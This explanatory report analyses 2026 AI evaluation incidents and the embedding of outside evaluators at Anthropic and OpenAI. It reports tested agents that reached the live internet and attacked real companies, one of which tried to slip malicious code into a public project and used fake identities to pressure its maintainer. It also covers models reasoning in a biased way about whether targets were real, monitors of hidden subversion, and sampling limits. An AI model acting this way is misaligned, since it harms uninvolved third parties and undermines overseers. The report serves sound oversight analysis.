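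Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected to this way of counting. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* quotes him as saying that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". He also complained that outsiders could not check anything in the account, which gave no total for the incidents. He is right about the counting, because a company whose systems a model has entered needs to know about its own case, whether or not the same fault affected others.

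Irregular's description also fits poorly with Anthropic's. Anthropic wrote that each of its first three incidents involved a different fictional scenario, and only one of them began with the clash of names. All three involved the open connection. Irregular's statement about its timing was also misleading. It said it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers", though elsewhere in the same post it mentioned only "some of the relevant parties". Google had not yet commented. A reader who took the first phrase literally would have concluded that the only developers involved were those that had already commented.

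The incidents came from a failure in the test conditions. Irregular and its clients believed that the models were isolated when they were not, so the models could attack real companies even if Irregular measured their hacking skills perfectly. The incidents do not show that Irregular misjudged how dangerous a model was, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI reported that it had cleared a model it should have failed.

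In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend). But by September it believed that some of the models had been reckless and had reasoned in a biased way about whether their targets were real. Anthropic's testing before release had not revealed a problem this serious. The gap was in its checks on its models' behaviour, which are separate from Irregular's assessments of hacking ability.

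### Why four clients did not amount to four checks

Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that the incidents were mainly a supplier-management problem. All four developers had used the same supplier's infrastructure, so one fault there was enough to affect them all. The incidents would have been evidence about the models if the developers had lost control of them independently.

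With four sophisticated clients, one might expect at least one of them to notice an open connection early. But this was a common-cause failure, and the value of an extra check depends on how much it has in common with the others. Suppose that two checks each have a probability p of missing a fault. Let ρ (the Greek letter rho) be the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if the checks fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. The chance that both miss the fault is

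p² + ρp(1−p)

The first term is the chance that two independent checks both fail. The second is the extra risk from whatever the checks have in common. The formula follows from the definition of correlation, ρ = (P(both fail) − p²) / (p(1−p)).

If each check misses the fault 20% of the time, the formula gives these results:

| Correlation (ρ) | Chance that both checks miss the fault | Share of the first check's misses that the second catches |
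|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

A second check loses half its value even if the correlation between the two checks' misses is 0.5. Independence can also matter more than quality. Two independent checks that each miss 20% of faults will both miss 4% of them, while two checks that each miss 10%, with a correlation of 0.5, will both miss 5.5%.

The disclosures do not give enough information to estimate ρ for the Irregular case, but it was probably high. If a client relied on Irregular's belief that an environment was isolated, the client would repeat any mistake Irregular made. Adding a third or fourth client would not have helped. For the same reason, OpenAI's use of several outside assessors protects it from this kind of fault only if the assessors do not share infrastructure or rely on each other's assurances.

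Anthropic eventually found the fault by checking records of what the models had done, which could show internet access regardless of what anyone had said about the setup. Sharing a supplier also had one advantage, because once Anthropic had reported the fault, Irregular could fix it for everyone and warn the other developers within days.

### The UK institute's own incident

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident in the same month, though with a different cause. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 test runs of seven models on simulated networks. In 10 of them, AI agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer.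 The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

AISI had connected the models to the internet on purpose, so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the developers' filters against misuse. The instructions did not specify how the agents could use the internet. In some runs, an error in the instructions also led an agent to believe it could not complete the task within the rules. AISI admitted that it had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier, weaker models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved.

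The actions began on 25 July. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the activity within about an hour. The problem was detected far sooner than Irregular's fault, but through general security monitoring, because AISI had no system for watching the test as it ran. AISI also published the number of runs, the models involved and its own mistakes, which makes its account much easier to assess than Irregular's.

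AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by 1 October the institute had tightened its controls on internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and changed how it designs tests. It then resumed most of its work.

In August AISI, a public body that examines other organisations' models, also said that it intended to have METR independently review the incident, though the two had not yet settled the scope. Anthropic made a similar arrangement for its four incidents. For an initial eight weeks, its agreement gives METR wide access to transcripts and lets employees share confidential information.

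Both decisions are welcome, but they would make METR the outside reviewer of three major incidents that summer, since it had already investigated the attack on Hugging Face. METR has a record of criticising the developers it works with, and few other organisations could do the job. Still, if METR's way of reading transcripts overlooks some kind of problem, all three investigations could miss it.

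### Who should have checked the connection

Irregular had the most direct responsibility. It built the environments, so it was best placed to know how they connected to the outside world, and it could fix a fault for every client at once. Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec told The Record that this kind of monitoring was essentially Irregular's job, and that the company should have solved the problem before selling its services.

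The developers also bore some responsibility. They had supplied powerful models without the usual safeguards, and Anthropic's instructions told its models they had no internet access, which Anthropic had not verified. Anthropic accepted that both companies could have checked every route to the internet before testing began and watched the logs during the tests. It said it would approach the fixes as if the responsibility were its alone. It has since set security requirements that contractors must meet before they run its unreleased models without cyber safeguards.

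Rather than rely on the supplier's word, a client could run an ordinary program inside the environment before each test to try to contact outside addresses, and cancel the test if any attempt succeeds. This would probably have found the open connection. The check could still miss some routes out, because a setting can change afterward, and OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face from an environment that was isolated until they found a flaw in it. Someone therefore also needs to watch the connection during the test.

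Irregular argues that such monitoring is difficult because the logs of a hacking test are full of behaviour that looks like an attack. This is a reasonable point about tests that deliberately allow internet access. It is much weaker for an environment with no intended connection, where any successful contact with an outside address is a sign that something is wrong, whatever the model was trying to do.

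On 16 October, three US agencies issued voluntary guidance for organisations that train or evaluate advanced agents, which would cover both Irregular and its clients. The guidance concerns "super intelligence" (SI), the agencies' term for highly capable AI. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, it recommends that operators let agents contact only approved addresses, test these controls beforehand, have them assessed by an outside party, and confirm that containment works before restarting after an incident. But when two organisations share a test, each can still assume that the other has checked the controls, unless their contract specifies who must do it.

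It is also unclear who is accountable to the companies that the models attacked, none of which had agreed to take part in a test. Martin asked Irregular, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta whether any of the affected organisations were considering legal action against them, and none replied. Google said it had notified the authorities about its own incidents.

### A right to find out later

Even careful checks will sometimes fail. A commentary in SC Media proposes that if an evaluator discovers a serious fault in its test environment, each client should have a contractual right to require it to trace that client's earlier runs and report which ones used the faulty setup.

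The proposal has two supporting parts. First, the evaluator would keep a dated record of every run, including the version of the environment, the model's safeguards and the network access actually in force. Second, it would have to notify a client of any serious fault in a system the client had used, even if the fault was found during another client's test. Many contracts require notice only when something goes wrong in the client's own project. The evaluator would not have to reveal anything confidential about its other clients.

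The records would have to show measured network access, because records of the intended setting would have wrongly described Irregular's environments as isolated. Accurate records would have made Anthropic's investigation much easier. Instead of looking up which runs had internet access, Anthropic had to infer it from transcripts, and its first attempt missed a set of runs.

The largest developers may need the proposed right least, since Irregular told them about the fault within days of hearing from Anthropic. A smaller client has less influence over its supplier. If it hears nothing, it cannot tell whether the evaluator checked its runs and found them unaffected or never checked them. The right would entitle it to an answer either way. Keeping the necessary records would cost the evaluator money, but probably less than reconstructing months of tests after a fault appears.

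A contractual right to notice would not help the public or the companies a model had attacked, because neither has a contract with the evaluator. Google received the notice that such a clause would require but made no announcement for about seven weeks.

Another evaluator, Trajectory Labs, was more open about a later incident. In October 2026, AI agents it was testing probed the website of the research group Epoch AI and impersonated its staff. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports that the agents accessed no private data. Epoch AI also proposed that evaluators should, at minimum, obtain informed consent before a test, actively monitor it, and report on it fully afterwards. Neely (2026) notes in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* that the two organisations published their accounts on the same day, and thinks Trajectory Labs was so open partly because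 it knew that Epoch AI would publish.

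## Evaluators placed inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He also pledged to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the same day that his company would follow, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He promised the evaluators "employee-like access".

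An evaluator with an employee's access could avoid some of the problems in METR's earlier reviews. In 2025 METR had to accept many of Anthropic's factual statements in good faith, and it had interviewed only one employee by the time it published. An evaluator working inside the company can look up a training record or ask the engineer who ran the job. But in October, CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) listed funding, the level of access and the reporting structure as questions the pledges had left unanswered. The White House accord of late September only encouraged companies to work with an outside evaluator, so Anthropic and OpenAI each settled the terms with the evaluators they chose.

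### METR's team at Anthropic

Anthropic announced its arrangement on 15 October. It gave six METR researchers company computers, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of its own risk-assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic's staff may talk to the six as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk. METR can publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices without asking for approval.

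Anthropic can still require METR to remove information in narrow, predefined categories. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified, as long as it does not reveal the material. METR had wanted roughly these terms after its review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, which Anthropic could have blocked altogether.

Press accounts differ on how these categories of information are restricted. CNA lists customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture as grounds for redaction. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists the same three as things that employees may not share with METR. If METR reads a document and then has to redact it, it can still use the document to form a judgment and can warn readers that evidence is missing, but it may not know that anything is missing if it never sees the document.

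Anthropic has been building three tiers of evaluators since 2025, and METR is the only one in the highest tier. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. One of them is SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks. Evaluators in the middle tier see more than those in the lowest and can publish without permission.

Anthropic is sensible to extend trust gradually when its confidential material is at stake. But because Anthropic decides who moves to a higher tier, evaluators in lower tiers have a reason to avoid conflict with it. The veto in the lowest tier also makes published results harder to interpret, because readers cannot rule out that Anthropic blocked an unfavourable one, though there is no evidence that it has.

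Anthropic also uses the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, and it has begun talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face. Anthropic has set out four conditions for an outside evaluator: expertise, sufficient access, freedom to publish, and economic and operational independence from the developer. Accenture's independence is doubtful because the two firms announced a joint business group in December 2025 to help large companies adopt Claude. A finding that Claude was unsafe could therefore hurt Accenture's business. Financial auditors have a similar conflict when they sell consulting services to a company whose accounts they audit.

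Anthropic compares METR's role to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison is accurate about daily access, but banks do not choose their examiners, who answer to a public authority that can order a bank to change its conduct. Anthropic chose METR, whose main power if it finds something wrong is to publish its findings.

### What redactions can do to a report

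METR's 5 November report shows how much information redactions can withhold from readers even when the evaluator has seen nearly everything. METR had studied how fast Anthropic's models were improving and how much of that speed came from AI itself. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish explained in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the work began before the September pledge and was separate from the embedded team. The report therefore does not show how Anthropic will apply the newer terms.

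From 12 August to 29 October, METR examined data on training and computing power, saw results for unreleased models, and interviewed staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, though it was very unsure of that figure.

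The document Anthropic published with its Haiku 5.5 model reported a speed-up of 1.7 times. METR got 1.9 on Anthropic's own benchmark index because its inside access let it include unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The gap is well within METR's margin of error, but the extra data made the trend clearer. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who saw only the public models could argue that there had been a single jump, not a lasting change of pace.

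METR also used its access to discount weak evidence. In informal polls on Anthropic's internal Slack, employees had estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR gave these estimates very little weight because employees had put little effort into them and because one person's faster work does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions. METR acknowledged that the public would have to trust its judgment more than is ideal. McCandlish accepted this too, writing "We redacted a lot". He argued that an explanation of what drove the speed-up was commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

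That is a fair argument, since publishing the evidence might increase the risk that METR was warning about. But without the evidence, readers have little basis for judging some important claims. For example, METR saw no sign of a major obstacle that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible obstacles. METR said that its understanding of them had changed several times during the project and that it was not confident in the conclusion, and outsiders cannot tell whether the evidence deserves more or less confidence than METR gave it.

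### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI had not yet signed its own agreements when a dispute began over how its employees dealt with outside evaluators. Around the beginning of October, it dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR during the investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI accused the three of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

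The researchers denied wrongdoing. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him orally that it had fired him over how he had communicated with METR, without saying what he had done or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was that he had warned for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said that OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denied.

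In a joint letter to OpenAI's safety committees, the three wrote that they had coordinated with board members and senior executives when dealing with outside parties. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) adds that, according to the letter, Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Wang had accidentally clicked on a sensitive email and told an executive about it. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that the three also denied being the source of a press report about new OpenAI model designs that are harder to monitor. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside evaluators and not to use the dismissals as a pretext for abandoning it.

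OpenAI replied on 9 October that an investigation had found clear violations of its policies on sensitive information. It also said it had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", according to the statement in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns and said it was very forgiving of good-faith mistakes. It agreed with the researchers that monitoring is important, and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

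Outsiders cannot settle this dispute because OpenAI did not say what the further breach was. It said that it generally keeps employment matters private, which is normal for an employer. The researchers gave detailed denials, but they could respond only to the accusations they had heard.

The dismissals could still affect embedded evaluation whichever side is right. Balesni said that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outside groups. This is a dismissed employee's account of other people's feelings, so it is weak evidence of how common the fear was. But three people who had worked closely with outsiders lost their jobs at the same time, two of them said that contact with evaluators was the stated reason, and OpenAI published no example of what they had done wrong. Employees who do not know what is allowed will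 probably say less to evaluators. OpenAI could reduce the problem by giving staff written examples of what they may share.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. It had tried a smaller arrangement from 21 July to 11 August, when METR and the research group Redwood Research each sent one person to test its system for monitoring internal agents. OpenAI escorted both researchers on site, and the devices it issued them never left the premises, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The two groups gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, and they could not disclose on their own what OpenAI had redacted.

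Apollo's agreement is the most detailed. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether safeguards would catch them. Apollo will assess four claims:

1. Training did not give the models an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour, do not bring out subversion.
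3. The models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

The second and third claims depend heavily on the fourth. If a model can work against its developer without writing down anything suspicious, testers and monitors who read its reasoning would see nothing wrong, and their failure to find subversion would be little evidence that none had occurred. If Apollo wrongly concluded that the reasoning was detectable, it could also become too confident about the tests and the internal records.

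Apollo plans two reports, which will include the questions it could not assess. It can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions, which is an improvement on the summer pilot. But it cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

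This rule has a reasonable purpose, because an employee may be mistaken or may know only part of a story. The rule about whom Apollo may talk to is harder to defend. OpenAI approves certain employees in advance to speak with Apollo. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee who wants to report a problem that managers have ignored would therefore have to let the company know first, and few people are likely to do that so soon after the October dismissals.

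METR's first task is to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. METR can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey of misaligned behaviour. The two have also agreed in principle on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, but have not settled its scope.

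Transluce will examine whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are good enough and cover enough. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. thezvi thinks this looks much like contract work and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, which suggests it values its independence, but its job is still closer to improving the product than to judging it.

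| Evaluator | Scope | Access | Duration | Payment | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people with tools similar to those of internal risk teams; open conversation with staff | No end date announced | None | No veto; redactions in predefined categories, on which METR may comment |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Narrow reviews | Lowest of three tiers | Unclear | Unclear | Anthropic must approve |
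| Apollo at OpenAI | Four claims about subversion | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems; approved staff | Four months | Unclear | OpenAI may redact confidential material; statements by staff need attestation or independent proof |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one training run | Samples of model versions, outputs and monitoring records | Unclear | None | OpenAI may redact confidential material |
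| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of alignment tests | Selected models, tests, results and safety documents; some researchers | Six weeks; about eight more planned for early 2027 | Unclear | No public results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training | Model internals | Unclear | Unclear | Publishes some findings; reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

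### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's promise

Many safety researchers thought the November agreements fell well short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. This fits OpenAI's descriptions, which mention researchers who can provide context to Apollo and Transluce but not to the other two. Von Arx also objected that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's Slack, where they would see what employees tell each other.

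Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to withdraw quietly. Balesni wrote that, in his last week at the company, he had seen outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. He had asked colleagues why these negotiations were happening, since Altman had already committed to much more, and nobody had a good answer.

Another gap is that, as thezvi notes, none of the four assessors has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. California sued OpenAI in the same week, and its attorney general alleged that the company's culture put growth ahead of safety. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, he described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A court may reject those claims, but they raise the kind of question that METR can investigate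 at Anthropic and that no assessor has been asked to investigate at OpenAI.

OpenAI answered that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors would get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

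Developers also have security reasons for caution. CNA reports that they worry evaluators might carry secrets to rivals. Attackers could also steal secrets from an evaluator. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models earlier in the year and had later probed its public-facing systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. An evaluator that holds confidential records from several developers would be an attractive target, so developers can reasonably limit what information evaluators take off-site.

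But security explains only some of the limits. Keeping assessors' devices on the premises protects secrets. Making an employee go through the company before talking to an assessor does much less for security, because the assessor has already signed a confidentiality agreement and may be reading more sensitive material than the employee could describe. The assessors do not have employee-like access in the ordinary sense. They still have more access than most outside evaluators had a year earlier, and OpenAI calls this a first phase. OpenAI could show that it means to keep the original promise by letting assessors choose whom they interview and by giving at least one of them a mandate to examine its safety practices.

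### Can a company choose an independent evaluator?

METR works inside both companies, so doubts about its independence affect its findings on both. Critics can point to its sources of support, its staff's links to the industry, and the fact that the companies choose it.

METR refuses payment for its risk assessments, so a developer cannot buy a verdict. But METR still needs the companies' cooperation, and it also uses the free access they provide for its own research and engineering, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. It is unclear whether donations could support a larger group of evaluators. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the field needs a viable business model.

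Personal ties are harder to assess. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, spent three years at OpenAI and left in 2022. She told TIME, in *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, that she had been one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees and thought a neutral outside organisation should develop evaluations. Her history makes shared assumptions a more plausible worry than loyalty to OpenAI. Evaluators who trained at the same companies as a developer's staff may agree with them about which risks matter and which evidence is convincing, and so may overlook the same things.

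A stronger objection is that a developer can choose its evaluator, which is a problem even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose five honest evaluators would judge a system differently because their methods differ. A developer that knows their methods can invite the one most likely to agree with it. The public then gets a more favourable answer than a randomly chosen evaluator would have given, even though nobody put pressure on anyone.

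The record does not suggest that Anthropic chose METR for this reason. In May 2026 METR concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its argument about the risks of automated research, and Anthropic still gave METR the highest level of access five months later. The November report is weaker evidence of independence. Its finding that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed was awkward for the company because Amodei had just called for a slowdown, but it may have pleased some investors as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public. McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

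A good record also does not solve the problem with the arrangement, since another developer could choose less carefully. Critics quoted by CNBC compare the current system, in which the leading companies and their business partners write the rules, to asking the biggest banks to protect the public from a financial crisis. A partial safeguard would be to have several evaluators at each developer, as requested in the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter. Anthropic's highest tier had only one evaluator in October. OpenAI has four, but they answer different questions, so they may have few conclusions to compare.

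### What six people can cover

METR has six people at Anthropic, and Apollo has six at OpenAI. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He argued that employee-level access brings so many documents that a small team would spend most of its time keeping up with them. He also noted that large banks are examined by teams with rotating staff and methods based on decades of experience.

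A rough calculation supports him. When Anthropic searched its records after the Irregular incidents, an automated first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review. Six people each working 1,800 hours a year and spending one minute on each transcript would need about 14 years to read them all.

A team can read a random sample instead, but rare events are easy to miss that way. If a problem occurs in a share r of all runs, the chance that a sample of n runs contains at least one case is

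1 − (1 − r)^n

In Anthropic's first review of the Irregular tests, about one run in 23,500 involved an attack on a real organisation. If six evaluators each read 20 transcripts a day for 80 working days (about four months), they would read 9,600 transcripts and have about a 34% chance of seeing at least one such run. They would also have to recognise the attack in a hacking test transcript that can be hundreds of steps long.

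In practice, evaluators can use AI models to search the records and can concentrate on the runs most likely to contain trouble. Both methods help a lot, but a model used as a reviewer may accept the same faulty reasoning as the model under review, and choosing which runs to concentrate on requires someone to know where trouble is likely.

Free conversation with staff matters partly because employees "help you find your blind spots", as Von Arx put it. An engineer who mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week may save the team months of reading. METR's six people at Anthropic can get such a tip from almost anyone willing to talk, but Apollo's team can talk freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved, so a team of the same size will probably cover less.

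Six people can still do valuable work if they choose a few important questions. In the summer pilot, two people found new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring in three weeks. But a report from such a small team supports conclusions only about what the team examined, so readers need the list Apollo has promised of what the team could not examine.

### More coverage without a second opinion

OpenAI's four assessors will together look at more than any one of them could, but having four does not by itself mean they will check each other.

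Suppose a developer's safety case depends on four claims, exactly one of which is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. An assessor who examines the false claim has a 60% chance of noticing the error, independently of the other assessors. The developer can spread four assessors across the claims or concentrate them on fewer.

| How the four assessors are assigned | Chance of catching an error in a claim they examine | Overall chance of catching the error |
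|---|---|---|
| One on each of four claims | 60% | 60% |
| Two on each of two claims | 84% | 42% |
| Four on one claim | about 97% | about 24% |

Spreading the assessors out gives the best overall chance of catching the error, so OpenAI's approach is a reasonable start when qualified assessors are scarce. It is riskier for someone who relies on a particular claim, because the one assessor on that claim has a 40% chance of missing an error and nobody else is in a position to notice. If a release decision depends mainly on one claim, the developer would do better to put two assessors on it, even if a less important claim then gets none.

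The evaluators' tasks overlap a little. Transluce will judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. If it finds them poor, Apollo will have less reason to trust OpenAI's results when it assesses whether strong tests bring out subversion. METR may find misbehaviour in the largest training run that contradicts Apollo's view of what training encouraged, provided that Apollo looks at the same run. These overlaps could reveal unreliable evidence or a fact Apollo didn't expect, but they would not show whether Apollo reasoned correctly from its evidence, because nobody else is assigned to repeat its analysis.

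The four assessors also depend on OpenAI, which agreed on the scope of each assessment and provides the models and records. If a logging fault left some agent activity out of those records, several assessors could miss it for the same reason, as happened with the shared supplier in the Irregular case.

Anthropic instead gives one evaluator, METR, a broad mandate and deep access. METR can trace a problem from a training record to an incident without crossing into work assigned to another organisation. But no other outside evaluator has comparable access, so none is well placed to say that METR has misread something. Between 1 January and 5 November 2026, METR also published six reviews or tests of Anthropic's models and safety work, so much of the outside evidence about the company comes from METR.

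Either company could add a second check without doubling the work. OpenAI could ask METR to repeat part of Apollo's work on whether monitors can detect the reasoning behind subversion. Apollo's other claims depend heavily on the answer, and the scope of METR's monitoring assessment is still open. METR would need to choose the sample itself and reach its own conclusion before reading Apollo's. At Anthropic, a second evaluator could reread the evidence behind one of METR's main findings each year, including the parts Anthropic redacts from the public version.

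## Credit ratings: when regulators wrote private verdicts into law

METR can publish a critical report on Anthropic, but no law requires anyone to act on it. Credit rating agencies are also private evaluators, but from 1975 American regulators gave their ratings legal force. By 2007, a bond's rating often determined which investors could buy it and how much capital they had to hold against it.

A credit rating is an agency's opinion, on a given date, of how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. S&P and Fitch use a scale that runs from AAA, for borrowers with an extremely strong capacity to pay, down to D, for those in default. Moody's scale is similar. Bonds rated BBB− or above are investment grade, and the rest are speculative, or "junk". The scale lets an investor compare thousands of bonds without studying each borrower's accounts.

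### How an opinion became a permission

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, requires brokers to hold capital against losses. When calculating this capital, a broker must count each security at less than its market value, a deduction called a haircut. The SEC's *Report on the Role and Function of Credit Rating Agencies* (2003) explains that in 1975 the agency allowed a smaller haircut on investment-grade bonds because they were usually easier to sell and their prices moved less.

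The New York Stock Exchange and several states already used ratings in their rules, so the SEC was adopting a common practice. Only ratings from "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations" counted. SEC staff put S&P, Moody's and Fitch in this category because the market already used their ratings nationally. According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), the SEC never defined the term or specified how another agency could qualify.

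Other regulators then wrote ratings into their rules. The SEC limited money market funds mainly to securities in the top two rating categories for short-term debt. The Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies and Their Regulation* describes how bank regulators linked capital requirements to ratings and how savings institutions could not own bonds below investment grade. Private contracts also began to refer to the recognised agencies. Ratings now determined what an investor could own and how much capital it needed, whether or not they were accurate.

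This changed what an investor could gain by checking. Suppose a rule requires a bank to hold $2 of capital for every $100 of triple-A bonds and $8 for every $100 of lower-rated ones. The bank then needs $20 million of capital to hold $1 billion of triple-A bonds, instead of $80 million. If its analyst finds a triple-A bond that is riskier than its rating implies, that bond probably pays more interest than other triple-A bonds, say half a percentage point more. Buying $1 billion of it would earn the bank an extra $5 million a year on the same $20 million of capital, so a bank that cares mainly about this year's profit has a reason to prefer the riskier bond. If the analyst instead finds a lower-rated bond that is perfectly safe, the bank still needs $80 million of capital to hold $1 billion of it.

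Regulators also had less reason to check. A regulator that relies on ratings does not need staff who can value bonds, and without them it has little basis for disputing a rating. The SEC had some warning that this was risky. The agencies rated the energy company Enron a good credit risk until four days before it declared bankruptcy in 2001, and Senate staff concluded that the agencies had shown a disappointing lack of diligence. The SEC asked for comments on its use of ratings in 1994 and proposed a definition of a recognised agency in 1997, but by 2003 it had not acted on the proposal and was still asking whether its rules could do without recognised agencies.

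The effect of these rules is hard to separate from ordinary trust, since investors had used ratings for decades before 1975. But that trust went very far. Citigroup's chief executive told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress had set up to explain the crisis of 2007–2008, that his bank's holding $40 billion of mortgage bonds with top ratings would "not in any way have excited my attention". He had an obvious reason to present himself as uninformed, but this was still a remarkable thing for the head of a bank to say about such a large sum.

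### The triple-A mortgage securities

A mortgage-backed security gives investors a share of the payments on a pool of home loans. The bank that assembles it divides these payments into layers, called tranches. When borrowers stop paying, the lowest tranche takes the first losses, and the top tranche loses money only after those below it are used up. In principle, this can turn risky loans into a safe bond. Before the crisis, the agencies gave triple-A ratings to 80–95% of a typical deal backed by subprime loans (those to borrowers with weak credit) or by loans one step safer.

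The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found in its 2011 final report that Moody's had rated nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities triple-A between 2000 and 2007. Only six private companies in the United States had that rating in early 2010. In 2006 Moody's rated 30 mortgage-related securities triple-A every working day, and it later downgraded 83% of them.

The Commission's chairman had given somewhat different figures at a hearing in June 2010. HuffPost's *Moody's CEO Won't Say He's Sorry, Buffett Testifies* quotes him as counting 42,625 triple-A residential mortgage securities over the same years, with 9,029 in 2006, or about 36 per working day. By either count, Moody's was approving these securities very quickly, and the Commission found that, despite record profits, Moody's lacked the resources to do the job.

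The 83% figure counts downgrades, not defaults, so it does not measure how much investors lost. But the rules made a downgrade harmful even without a default. A holder might suddenly need more capital or have to sell when other holders of similar securities were in the same position. If regulators and investors had used many different measures of risk, one agency's correction would have forced fewer investors to act at once.

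The Commission concluded that the crisis "could not have happened without the rating agencies". This is a strong claim, and the Commission also blamed lenders, banks and the Federal Reserve. It found that financial firms had sampled the loans they were buying, knew that a significant share failed to meet basic standards, and sold the resulting securities without telling investors. Although the agencies did not create the bad loans, they made them much easier to sell to people who would not examine them.

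### One assumption behind many ratings

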